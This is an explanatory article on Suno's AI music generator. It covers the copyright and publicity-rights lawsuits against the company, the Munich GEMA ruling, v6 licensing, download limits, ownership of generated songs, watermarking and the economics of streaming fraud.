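Jeff Kaiser's experience more directly challenges the idea that generated songs take no effort. In Hypebot's *I Waited 30 Years to Hear My Songs* (2026), Kaiser describes writing lyrics in a notebook for nearly thirty years without being able to play an instrument or finish the melodies. Suno set one of the lyrics to music in about a minute. Kaiser was exhilarated, then spent most of the afternoon generating new versions. The next two songs took dozens of attempts, and Kaiser had made 26 songs by August 2026.

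Kaiser also spent nine months using ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to help describe the sounds he wanted, then found a seven-page guide to writing Suno prompts. With its help, he got a song called "She Came Out of the Blue" on the first attempt. The prompt specified a weathered country baritone, brushed percussion and no organ. Kaiser had nobody to give the words to, so the AI song did not replace a human version.

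This takes far more effort than typing a line about dinner into Messages, where a free user may have only ten attempts a day. Kaiser also writes as the songs' maker and doesn't report what friends thought of them. Listeners can't hear the thirty years or the dozens of attempts, and may not give much credit for them even if told about them. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* found that a writer's effort had no notable effect on whether people thought the use of AI needed disclosing.

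## The rightsholders' case: music used without permission

Record labels object that Suno copied other people's recordings and trained its models on them without permission or payment. They don't claim to own the song that someone generates about last night's dinner. In a complaint from August 2026, excerpted in MLex's *Record companies file second amended US copyright complaint against Suno* (2026), Universal and Sony allege that Suno copied their recordings "en masse" and that its product could not work otherwise. If they are right, a joke song sent to three friends in iMessage depends on that copying as much as a Suno song on Spotify does.

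A 30-second joke song probably doesn't lose any musician a sale, which is a good reason to think the extension does little harm by itself. But Suno made the copies for its whole service and earns subscription money from it, so the company may have needed permission even if one song is harmless.

When the extension came out in July, the complaint about unlicensed training applied to every song people sent with it. In September Suno replaced its older models with v6, the first model family it developed with record companies, and the two sides now disagree about whether v6 still depends on unlicensed music. By early December, Warner Music Group had settled with Suno and a court in Munich had ruled against it, but no court had ruled on the allegations in the American lawsuits.

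### What Suno has admitted

Suno does not deny copying recordings. In its first answer to the labels, in August 2024, it said its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet. It put the number of recordings in the tens of millions and accepted that they "presumably included" some the labels owned.

In a second answer, filed on 1 September 2026, Suno admitted that it had used YT-DLP, an open-source download program, to take audio from YouTube for training, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI*. Suno had told the labels much the same in May 2025, but this time it made the admission in its own formal pleading.

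The labels also searched the training data using Audible Magic, a service that recognises recordings by their audio fingerprints, and listed 61,026 of their own recordings. Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future of AI* reports that the labels called the list "only a small fraction" of the matches.

Suno and the labels now agree on most of what Suno did, and their main dispute is whether it was legal. Suno still contests some details, such as whether the labels' copyright registrations are valid.

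### The fair use defence

Suno's main defence is fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying of protected works without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Suno describes its training as a process "invisible to the public" that leads to a "non-infringing new product", meaning that people hear only the new songs and not the copies.

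Suno can point to *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which judges in California found that training language models on books was fair use. William Alsup, the judge in the Anthropic case, thought the use highly transformative because the chatbot's output did not resemble the books. Suno could likewise argue that its songs do not resemble the recordings it trained on. It also noted in its September answer that the labels do not appear to allege that its songs infringe their recordings.

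The labels rely more on the argument that Suno's songs compete with the recordings it learned from. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports that they cite Deezer's finding that AI tracks made up more than half of daily uploads in July 2026. Uploads are a weak measure of competition, since few people may listen to those tracks. Texted songs are even weaker evidence, because a person who plays a song from a friend probably would not have streamed a Universal track otherwise. But the judge will consider Suno's whole service, including songs that subscribers release commercially.

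How Suno got the recordings may hurt it more. Alsup also held that downloading pirated books was not fair use, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty*, and Anthropic then agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion. Universal and Sony want a court to treat Suno's YouTube downloads the same way.

### The major labels' suit of June 2024

Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno for copyright infringement in federal court in Massachusetts in June 2024, naming 560 recordings. They asked for a declaration that Suno had used their recordings without permission, an order to stop, and $150,000 per recording, according to Manatt's *Major Labels File Suit Against AI Music Start-Ups for Unlicensed Training*. The labels did not request a preliminary injunction, which would have restricted Suno during the case, so Suno was free to keep adding features, including the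 one in Messages.

On 18 August 2026 Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV allowed Universal and Sony to add a claim about "stream ripping", or saving streamed audio as files. YouTube uses a lock called the rolling cipher to prevent this. According to the Munich Regional Court (LG München I, 2026), each video has a visible web address for the page and a hidden one for the file, and YouTube frequently changes how it creates the hidden one. The labels say Suno broke a US law against bypassing such locks.

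CMU's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit after judge gives all clear* (2026) suggests that the new claim could make it easier for the labels to defeat the fair use defence. Suno's lawyers called it "a gambit" to get around that defence. They argue that the law protects locks on access to a work, not locks on copying it, a distinction that matters because anyone can play most YouTube videos for free. Suno also disputes that the labels are the injured party. Judge Saylor has allowed the labels to make the claim but has not decided whether it is correct.

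On the same day, he refused to let the labels add the 61,026 recordings to the case. Evidence gathering was due to end on 30 September. Under the timetable reported in the summer, motions that could decide the case are due by 9 April 2027, so a ruling on fair use is unlikely before then.

### Warner's settlement and the licences for v6

Warner left the lawsuit in November 2025, when it settled with Suno and licensed music to the company. Suno agreed to launch licensed models in 2026, retire the old ones, and limit downloads. The settlement did not establish whether the earlier training was legal.

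The settlement amount is not public. A figure of $500 million circulates online, but better sources do not support it. Music Business Worldwide gives no amount in its accounts of the deal, and Suno's product chief, Jack Brody, declined to tell Axios the financial terms of the company's partnerships. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the damages at stake in the lawsuit. Even at the maximum of $150,000 each, damages for the 560 recordings would have totaled $84 million, and Warner owned only some of them. Warner could have threatened to add more recordings, so a larger payment is possible.

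Two other companies followed Warner. On 12 August 2026, BMG signed a deal that covered its recordings and songwriting catalogue and settled Suno's past use of its music. Believe, a French music company that owns the distributor TuneCore, announced its partnership on 8 September, five months after blocking the distribution of songs made with Suno.

When v6 came out the next day, most of the licensed training music seems to have been Warner's. Axios described the training data as Warner music and Suno's user data, with music from BMG, Believe and TuneCore "now being added". Brody told Music Business Worldwide (*Suno launches v6 AI music models*, 2026) that Warner chose which music to hand over, and that Suno would share part of its revenue with its partners, who decide how to distribute it. That does not guarantee that a particular singer agreed to the training or will get much from it.

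### The Munich ruling

The Munich Regional Court ruled against Suno on 31 July 2026, two weeks after the Messages launch. GEMA, a German society that manages rights for songwriters, composers and publishers, had sued over six works, including "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". Its case concerned the compositions rather than the recordings. A songwriter can own a song's melody while a label owns the recording.

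GEMA's staff and lawyers typed the original lyrics, the title and a style such as "80s, Synth pop" into two older versions of Suno, v3.5 and v4. They gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. They entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", a German pop hit, and 124 times for "Big in Japan", but only four times for "Mambo No. 5". GEMA then chose the output it thought showed the copying most clearly.

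The judges compared the music themselves and refused Suno's request for a court-appointed expert. They found that the outputs were recognisably close to the originals. The prompts had not specified a melody, so the judges concluded that the melodies came from the model, which must have memorised the works. According to CMS, a law firm that summarised the case, Suno had argued that its models contain only mathematical patterns and that GEMA's prompts were mainly responsible for the results. The judges replied that probabilities inside a model can amount to a copy, much as an MP3 is a copy of a song even though it leaves out some of the sound.

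The way the models work supported this inference. LG München I describes v3.5 and v4 as containing a diffusion model as well as a transformer, which predicts tokens in order. Shulman's description of the system as autoregressive was therefore incomplete, at least for those versions. Both parts give the same result for the same input, and randomness comes in only afterwards, when the system draws the next token.

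The court found that Suno had infringed copyright in two countries, by copying the works for training in the United States and by keeping copies of the model on servers in Germany to give German users quick results. A German exception for text and data mining did not protect Suno because, in the judges' view, it covered the analysis of patterns but not the permanent storage of the works, and because Suno had bypassed YouTube's copy protection to get them.

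The German judges applied US law to Suno's training in the United States and decided all four fair use factors against the company. According to JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music*, they distinguished the Anthropic and Meta rulings because users in those cases had not received copies of the training material, whereas Suno had produced close imitations from simple prompts.

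That reasoning may not help Universal and Sony much. Saylor does not have to follow a German court, and the labels have not alleged in his court that Suno's songs copy theirs, whereas the Munich judges relied heavily on such copies. The judges' reasoning about the market also has a weak point, because it holds only if many of Suno's visitors enter the lyrics of existing songs. They noted that Suno had 2.21 million visitors in a single month and thought the effect would be significant even if only one prompt in 176 produced a close imitation.

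For the same reason, GEMA's test is a poor guide to most songs in Messages. New words about dinner give the model no famous lyrics to match with a famous tune. But a user who pastes in the words of "Forever Young" for a friend's birthday is doing almost exactly what GEMA's staff did, and GEMA told the court that Suno users do this regularly. On the court's reasoning, Suno, not the user, would be responsible for the copy produced from such a simple prompt.

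Courts may also disagree about memorisation. PPC Land contrasts the ruling with one from November 2025, in which the High Court of England and Wales found that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, did not store copies of its training images. The Munich judges wrote that some models do not memorise their training data.

The Munich judgment is not final. Suno said it was considering all options, including an appeal, but no report confirms that it filed one. GEMA can still enforce the main prohibitions if it deposits €150,000 as security for each, and Suno faces fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court also held Suno liable for damages on three of the works and the "Mambo No. 5" chorus, but did not set an amount.

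Other owners of compositions have sued Suno. Koda, GEMA's Danish counterpart, sued in Copenhagen in November 2025, and the Canadian society SOCAN filed a claim on 2 September 2026. Round Hill Music, a publisher, sued Suno and the data-scraping company Bright Data in August. Round Hill said its damages could exceed $1 billion and that it did not intend to settle. Music Business Worldwide listed all three disputes as open when v6 came out and reported no ruling in any of them.

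### Does v6 still depend on unlicensed music?

On 18 September 2026, nine days after the release of v6, Universal and Sony filed a second suit against Suno. It covers 60,202 recordings beyond the 560 in the first suit. Saylor had suggested a separate case when he refused to expand the first one, and he is now in charge of both. According to PayAuthors, the labels claim that Suno copied recordings from after 1972, copied older ones, and bypassed YouTube's lock. The case was at an early stage in December.

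The labels also argue that Suno found a "roundabout way" to train v6 itself on unlicensed music, according to *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026). Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026) likewise describes the allegation as indirect reuse. Suno denies it, and Brody had already told Music Business Worldwide that Suno trained v6 "entirely from scratch" on data that included nothing from Universal or Sony.

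Both sides could be partly right. Suno trained its older models on unlicensed recordings, and v6 draws on what Suno learned about people's preferences from those models. The new models may therefore have benefited indirectly from Universal's recordings, even if Suno never trained them on any.

How much they owe depends on what Suno carried over. The company told Music Business Worldwide that the user data in v6 was preference data, not audio that users had uploaded. Suno makes two versions of each song and looks for signs of which one the user liked better. A choice between two songs contains at most one bit of information, the amount in a single yes or no. The EnCodec example from earlier gives a sense of how little that is. A 30-second clip takes 6,000 tokens, each chosen from 2,048 (or 2¹¹) possibilities, so it can hold

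6,000 × 11 = 66,000 bits

If Suno kept only the choices, v6 can have inherited people's tastes but hardly any of the music.

Suno's explanation rules out training on uploads, but not on songs its older models generated. Its terms let it use those songs to improve its models, and Begeek's summary of Suno's reply to the labels includes users' creations among the training material. Whether v6 learned from the old songs depends largely on how Suno trained it on preferences, which Suno has not disclosed. If Suno used scores, it could have applied them only to new songs from v6, in which case v6 would never have processed the old ones. If it trained v6 on pairs of old songs, v6 would have learned from music made by the unlicensed models.

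Brody's defence of the new models may also help the labels. When asked how v6 could be better than its predecessors without Universal's and Sony's recordings, he said that much of the improvement came from research, design and tuning to people's preferences, not from the training data. This is plausible, but the more v6 builds on lessons from the older models, the more the labels can argue that Suno is still profiting from their music.

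Even if the labels prove this history, they will need to persuade the judge that training on an AI model's songs, or on people's opinions of them, infringes the copyright in the recordings used to train that model. This is harder to argue than direct copying, which Suno has admitted. On the public evidence, the labels have a strong case that v6 benefited from the earlier training, but their case that this was illegal is much less certain.

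### Elvis Presley, Eminem and a class action over identity

Two more lawsuits followed on 6 November 2026, both in federal court in California. Elvis Presley's estate and owners of rights in his music accuse Suno of using his name, image and likeness and of infringing copyright (Henderson, 2026, *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*). They rely partly on Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law that protects people's voices as well as their names and likenesses.

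Eminem's publisher filed the other suit, according to Loupia (2026) in *Suno fait l’objet de deux nouvelles plaintes pour des imitations présumées d’Elvis*, though some headlines said the rapper himself had sued. The publisher alleges that Suno's songs copy Eminem's lyrics, while Presley's side alleges that they imitate Presley's voice. Suno, however, says it blocks requests that name an artist. Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement* reports that the plaintiffs want hundreds of millions of dollars in damages. No ruling in either case had been reported by early December.

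The Eminem suit could matter beyond its size because it is about the songs Suno produces. If a court finds that they repeat his lyrics, Suno will have a harder time calling the result of its training a "non-infringing new product", and other rightsholders could use the finding against its fair use defence.

The country singer Jason Isbell, the musician David Lowery and two others had already filed a proposed class action in Massachusetts on 31 August. Stereogum's *Jason Isbell, David Lowery, & More Sue Suno* (2026) notes that their claims do not depend on copyright. The plaintiffs accuse Suno of linking artists' names to their styles and making money from it. The case now relies on publicity rights, which let people control commercial uses of their identity, in 14 states and Puerto Rico, and on an Illinois law about biometric data.

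Suno asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects using an artist's name to describe a style (Klein, 2026, *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*). It also argued that the four plaintiffs could not sue under the laws of states where they did not live.

On 24 November the plaintiffs filed a new complaint, joined by 16 others, including the Chicks and the estate of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón. The next day Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss. Houghton (2026), in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*, treats this as a setback for Suno, but also reports that Kelley denied the motion "in light of the new filing". That filing had replaced the complaint Suno wanted dismissed. The case continues, but the decision does not indicate that Kelley rejected the free-speech argument, and Suno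 can raise it again.

The plaintiffs also say that v6 still responds to their names. They report that the prompt "Willie Colón" produced a salsa track with trombones and his name in the lyrics, and that "Franz Nicolay", another plaintiff, produced folk-punk with an accordion. Suno replies that its filter replaces such names with general descriptions. The two accounts are compatible, since "salsa with trombones" is a general description of Colón's music. The court has to decide whether Suno may sell a service that turns artists' names into such descriptions. If the plaintiffs can reproduce the lyrics containing Colón's name, Suno will have more difficulty explaining them as a matter of style.

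Suno's licences do not settle this dispute, because a label can license a recording without having the right to license the singer's identity. The plaintiffs rely on that difference, which matters most for people who name an artist when they text a song, like the mother who turned her daughter's messages into a song in the style of Avril Lavigne. If the plaintiffs win, Suno may have to refuse such prompts or ignore the name. Because nobody owns a genre, a request for early-2000s pop-punk would still work.

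### What the cases could change in Messages

Suno would have to pay any damages itself, and the total could vary enormously depending on the amount awarded per recording. None of the suits described here is against people who text songs, so the main risk to those users is that the service becomes worse, more expensive or unavailable.

| Amount per recording | First suit (560 recordings) | Second suit (60,202 recordings) |
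|---|---|---|
| $200, which Suno says could apply if it infringed innocently | $112,000 | $12 million |
| $3,000, roughly what Anthropic agreed to pay per book | $1.7 million | $181 million |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $84 million | $9 billion |

The Anthropic rate comes from *KI-Flash* (2026), an analysis of the Munich ruling by the law firm SKW Schwarz. The labels also want up to $2,500 for each bypass of YouTube's copy protection, which would add about $150 million to the second suit if Suno did it once per recording. The $9 billion maximum is well above investors' June valuation of Suno. A bill at the Anthropic rate would be less than half of what investors put in this year, so Suno could survive it, though with difficulty.

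CMU (2026) suggests the labels hope the mere threat of multi-billion-dollar damages will push Suno into licensing deals. The form of those deals would matter to people who text songs. Free songs would add almost nothing to Suno's bill if it paid a share of its revenue, but they would become expensive if it paid a fee for each song. At an illustrative one cent each, 7 million songs a day would cost about $26 million a year. Suno might then reduce the 50 free credits a day, which would hurt people who send joke songs more than songwriters who pay for Suno.

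A ban on the older models would change little, because Suno has already retired them. A ruling against v6 would be more serious, because Suno might have to train another model without the old preference data, and the songs could get worse for a while. Suno could replace the model without redesigning the extension or changing the steps in Messages, because its models run on its own servers.

Regional limits are most likely in Germany, where a court has already issued an order. The order covers only six works and Suno versions v3.5 and v4, so it does not require Suno to withdraw the extension there. Suno could block the lyrics of those works or buy a licence from GEMA. But GEMA represents many more songs, and if it shows that v6 has memorised some of them too, Suno may decide that it is cheaper to switch off song generation in Germany than to fight over each song. In a group chat with members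 in Berlin and Boston, only the Boston members might then be able to make songs.

If Suno wins on fair use, the extension can continue much as it is. Suno would still face the claim about YouTube's copy protection, the artists' claims over their identities and the cases abroad. Those could lead Suno to refuse more prompts, but they are less likely to stop people from texting original songs to friends.

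## Whether songs made for a chat stay there

A joke song that stays in Messages hardly competes with recorded music, but if someone in the chat puts it on Spotify, it competes with every other track there for plays and royalties. So the labels and Suno also disagree about whether users should be able to take songs out of Suno. Suno changed its rules on this seven weeks after it launched the extension.

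### Walled gardens and open studios

Udio, a rival song generator, settled with Universal in October 2025 and switched off downloads. This made it a walled garden, a service where people can play songs but not download them. *Suno Download Limits*, a guide by Mubert, which competes with Suno and Udio, reports that Udio's users protested and got 48 hours to retrieve their old songs.

The labels' case for keeping songs inside the generator follows from Universal and Sony's argument in court about competition, since a song that cannot leave the generator cannot earn royalties on Spotify. Warner accepted weaker restrictions. Its November 2025 announcement with Suno, quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*, provided only for monthly download limits on paying users and an end to free downloads. Some musicians' groups are more hostile to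 Suno. One artists' rights coalition called it a "fraud-fodder factory" because people use it to make tracks in bulk and upload them to streaming services, in some cases to collect royalties on fake plays.

Suno's chief music officer, Paul Sinclair, argued in February 2026 for "open studios, not walled gardens". Shulman (2026) explains the company's position more fully in *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly*. He calls making personal songs, such as a lullaby for a child, "fundamentally different" from exporting music in bulk. He thinks Suno should make bulk export harder while preserving "the professional, creative, and personal ways people use Suno".

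The singer Ali Gatie told Axios that he uses Suno to turn rough ideas into demos, then finishes the songs with his producers. That would be difficult if the demos could not leave Suno. Gatie also lets fans remix his music on Suno, which they could still do if songs had to stay there.

A walled garden would affect people who text each other songs much less than it would affect Gatie. The extension is already close to one, since a friend reportedly needs Suno's app to hear the song. The main change would be that senders couldn't give the file to a friend with an Android phone, or post it on TikTok as the parents did in April.

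### Getting a song out of Messages

Suno has not said whether it saves a texted song to the sender's library. If it does, the sender can presumably extend, remix or cover it, as users can with other songs in their library. According to Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ*, users can do this even with songs from retired models, although the new version may sound different.

Users can also publish a song on their Suno page or keep it Link-Only. Free users have both options, according to Suno's *What rights do I have with the free plan?* Sharing a link may avoid the app requirement, because the friend could open the song's page in a browser. Publishing can expose a private joke to strangers even if nobody downloads the song, which is a bigger worry for the friend whose complaint supplied the lyrics than for the record labels. Suno encourages people to publish, and promised them an audience of millions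 of listeners in a 31 July essay called "Hit Publish. Here's why."

If Suno does not save the song, the bubble in the chat may be the only place to play it, and the sender would have no official way to download it. Either friend could still record it as it plays. Suno's terms forbid this, and the recipient probably agreed to them too when opening an account in the app. Music Business Worldwide notes that Suno has not explained how it would catch people who record songs. Suno seems unlikely to pursue anyone for recording a 30-second joke song.

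### The end of free downloads

In February 2026, three months after the Warner announcement, free users could still download MP3s, according to Suno's *Why can't I download wav files?* Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service*, published on 10 August 2026, set the change for 3 September. From then, Pro subscribers could download 20 songs a month and Premier subscribers 60. Free users got seven "trial" downloads for life, slightly more than the Warner announcement had allowed them.

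A song counts only once toward the download limit, however many times or in whatever formats the user downloads it, and subscribers who reach the limit can buy more downloads. Premier subscribers also get unlimited downloads from Suno Studio, the company's production program. But the limits apply to old songs as well as new ones, so a Pro subscriber with 400 songs would need 20 months to download them all without paying extra.

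The free allowance has since shrunk. Mubert reports that by 14 October, Suno's help centre offered the seven downloads only to accounts opened before 3 September, while newer accounts got occasional trial downloads. Mubert has an interest in making Suno look restrictive, but Terms.law's *Suno AI Music Rights*, a legal guide, also reports that Suno's pricing page listed no monthly downloads for free users on 29 November. Someone who installs Suno today because a friend texted a song may not be able to download anything for free.

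On 2 December, Suno's page for the text-to-song trend still promised free users songs they could "download and share anywhere". That promise reflects the rules in force when the trend began. The pricing page is more reliable because it matches the September policy. A parent who opens a free account to follow Suno's instructions may therefore reach the last step and find that downloading the MP3 requires a $10 subscription.

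### Who owns a texted song?

Users' rights under Suno's terms depend on their plan. The table covers songs in a user's library, and would cover songs made in Messages if Suno saves them to that library.

| | Free | Pro | Premier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play and share on Suno | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Download | No monthly allowance | 20 songs a month | 60 songs a month, or unlimited from Suno Studio |
| Sell or release | No | Only songs downloaded under the plan | Only songs downloaded under the plan |
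| Receive Suno's own rights in the song | No | Yes | Yes |

By late November, Suno also sold a Platinum plan with 120 downloads for $120 a month. Terms.law points out that the clause transferring Suno's rights names only Pro and Premier, so Platinum subscribers may want to ask whether it covers them.

In that clause, quoted by ConductAtlas, Suno gives subscribers "all of its right, title and interest" in any song they generated that it owns. Free users get no such transfer, though Terms.law found no statement that Suno owns all their songs. Subscribers who cancel keep their permission to sell downloaded songs. Remixes are for personal use on every plan, so if a friend uses Suno's remix feature on a texted song, neither person can release the result commercially.

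Commercial rights are less clear for someone who makes a song on the free plan and subscribes later. Suno's FAQ grants them for "any song" that a user downloads as a paying subscriber, which seems to include older songs. Terms.law advises against assuming that it does.

Even a full transfer from Suno does not create a copyright. The US Copyright Office protects only what a human author contributed, and a short prompt generally doesn't count. If someone types "a country song about being late for dinner" and sends the result, probably nobody owns a US copyright in it. PCAM, a British society for composers of music for film, television and advertising, calls Suno's transfer "legally meaningless in practice" in *They Didn’t Own the Music Used to Create the Platform*. That slightly overstates the point, because the transfer at least makes it hard for Suno to claim the song later. It could also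 matter in Britain, where the law gives the copyright in a computer-generated work to the person who arranged for its creation. According to Terms.law, nobody has tested that rule on modern AI music.

Suno's *Can I register my songs with my region's copyright office?* says that American users own the copyright in lyrics they wrote entirely by themselves and can register them. By the same reasoning, if Suno sings a friend's long complaint about the landlord word for word, the friend owns the words. A sender who sold that song could therefore infringe the friend's copyright, and would hold no copyright in the music. A message like "Can I get Canes or Taco Bell?" is probably too short for anyone to own.

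### Hidden marks in the audio

On 6 August, Shulman promised that Suno would adopt new watermarking and fingerprinting technology "in the coming weeks" to help streaming services fight fraud. A watermark is a hidden signal in the audio. A fingerprint is a summary computed from the audio, which a service can use to recognise the song later.

Suno has not published its method, but a simple watermark shows how a signal too quiet to notice can still be detectable. The generator makes a secret sequence *w* of random +1s and −1s, one for each sample of the sound, and adds it at a very low volume, α:

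marked sample = original sample + α × *w*

To check a song, the detector multiplies each sample by the matching value of *w* and averages the results. The watermark contributes α to this average, because *w* × *w* is always 1. The music mostly cancels out, because *w* is negative as often as it is positive. The remainder is typically about *L*/√*n*, where *L* is the average level of the music and *n* is the number of samples.

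A 30-second clip has 1.44 million samples per channel, whose square root is 1,200. If the watermark is 200 times quieter than the music, it contributes *L*/200, six times the typical remainder of *L*/1,200. Chance would almost never produce a result that large. In a three-second excerpt, the watermark would be only about twice the typical remainder, which could easily be a coincidence. A texted song is therefore long enough to carry a detectable watermark, though in practice the watermark must also survive compression and attempts to remove it.

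A fingerprint is a summary of a song, such as the pattern of its strongest frequencies, and adds nothing to the song. Suno could store one for each song and let streaming services compare uploads against the collection. This would work even if someone had stripped out the watermark, but only for songs whose fingerprints Suno had stored.

The September terms allow Suno to mark a song with the plan it came from and whether the user had permission to download it. Users may not remove the marks to disguise a song's origin. A streaming service could, in principle, use the marks to tell whether someone recorded a song from a chat or a subscriber downloaded it with permission.

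The download limits and the new terms have taken effect, but it is less certain that Suno has started adding the marks. The terms allow Suno to add them but don't require it to. The EU's AI Act does require machine-readable marks, and Music Business Worldwide reports that generators already on the market had until 2 December to put them in their output, though this doesn't establish that Suno complied. Listeners might not learn much from the marks anyway, because Shulman wants artists and platforms to decide what to disclose.

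### Seven million songs a day

Walshe (2026), in *AI music has become ‘the Ozempic of the industry’*, wrote in October that Suno produces the equivalent of Spotify's entire catalogue every fortnight. Suno's figure of 7 million songs a day gives

7 million × 14 days = 98 million songs

Spotify has said for years that its catalogue has more than 100 million tracks, so the comparison is about right. If the catalogue has since grown to 150 million, Suno would need three weeks to match it.

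The 7 million figure counts every song generated, whether or not it was released. Suno makes two versions of each song, and users who dislike both try again. If the figure includes both versions, people asked for only 3.5 million songs. Many of the remaining songs are private jokes or experiments that nobody replays. The figure dates from the day the extension came out, so it includes hardly any songs made in Messages.

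The download limits also restrict how many songs can leave Suno. If all 2 million subscribers were on Pro and used every download, they would download 40 million songs a month, about a fifth of the 210 million Suno makes. The true number is probably far lower, but the limits alone would not prevent mass downloading.

Uploads to streaming services are a better measure of what reaches the public. Deezer's figures from July 2026 are the most useful, although the fullest version is second-hand, from *Suno's September 2026 Terms of Service* (VCG, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous writer. Fully AI-generated tracks from all generators made up a large share of uploads but only about 1 to 3 percent of listening, and up to 85 percent of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent.

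If the same proportion held in July, and the listening figure includes fake plays, real listening to AI music was as little as 0.15 to 0.45 percent of the total. That is weak evidence that listeners are abandoning human musicians. Fraud is a more immediate threat, because streaming services generally divide a pool of money by plays. If two plays in every hundred are fake and nobody notices, everyone else shares 98 percent of the money. Deezer says it excludes the fake streams it detects from royalty payments.

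### Would the limits stop fraud?

People who fake plays need many songs so that no single track gets a suspicious number of plays. Before September, a Pro subscriber could make and download 500 songs for $10, or 2 cents each. Pro now allows 20 downloads, which raises the price to 50 cents each, and Premier's 60 downloads for $30 cost the same per song. At an illustrative rate of a third of a cent per play, a song used to need six plays to cover its cost and now needs 150.

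Suppose a fraudster wants a million fake plays, worth about $3,300. Spreading them over 10,000 songs would give each song 100 plays but cost $5,000 in subscriptions, so the scheme would lose money. With 1,000 songs, the subscriptions would cost only $500 and the profit would be large, but each song would have 1,000 plays and the streaming service would be more likely to notice. The limits therefore work best together with good fraud detection.

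Suno Studio weakens the download limits because it allows unlimited export. A Premier subscriber who exported all 2,000 of a month's songs through Studio would pay 1.5 cents each, the same as before. VCG asks why unlimited export is acceptable in Studio if it is dangerous elsewhere. Studio may take more work per song, or Suno may watch its users more closely, but the company has not published evidence of either. VCG also points out that Suno presented the limits as a measure against abuse without mentioning that it had announced them with Warner nine months earlier. Suno probably wanted both to prevent abuse and to follow through on its announcement with Warner, and it also has a motive to sell extra downloads.

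### IngaRose

Some Suno songs are far from jokes between friends. "Celebrate Me", a song about getting through hardship, came out on 31 March 2026 under the name of IngaRose, a soul singer who does not exist. It spread through more than 300,000 TikTok videos, and by 17 April it was number one on the iTunes sales charts in the United States and worldwide. The act's Instagram profile says that humans wrote the lyrics and that the arrangements were "refined using Suno". The entertainment site Showbiz411 attributed the project to a producer in South Carolina because it resembled another AI act.

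Critics suspected bulk buying or bots, but no one has established either. The song did much worse on the Spotify and Apple Music charts. Few people still buy downloads, so a song can top the iTunes chart with a much smaller audience than it would need on Spotify.

Even so, "Celebrate Me" competed with human musicians in a way that a song about last night's sushi does not. Strangers paid for it, and it took a chart position from another record. Suno's September limits would not have prevented this, because releasing a song takes only one download, which the $10 plan covers. A walled garden would have kept the finished Suno recording off iTunes, but it would also have kept Gatie's demos from his producers.
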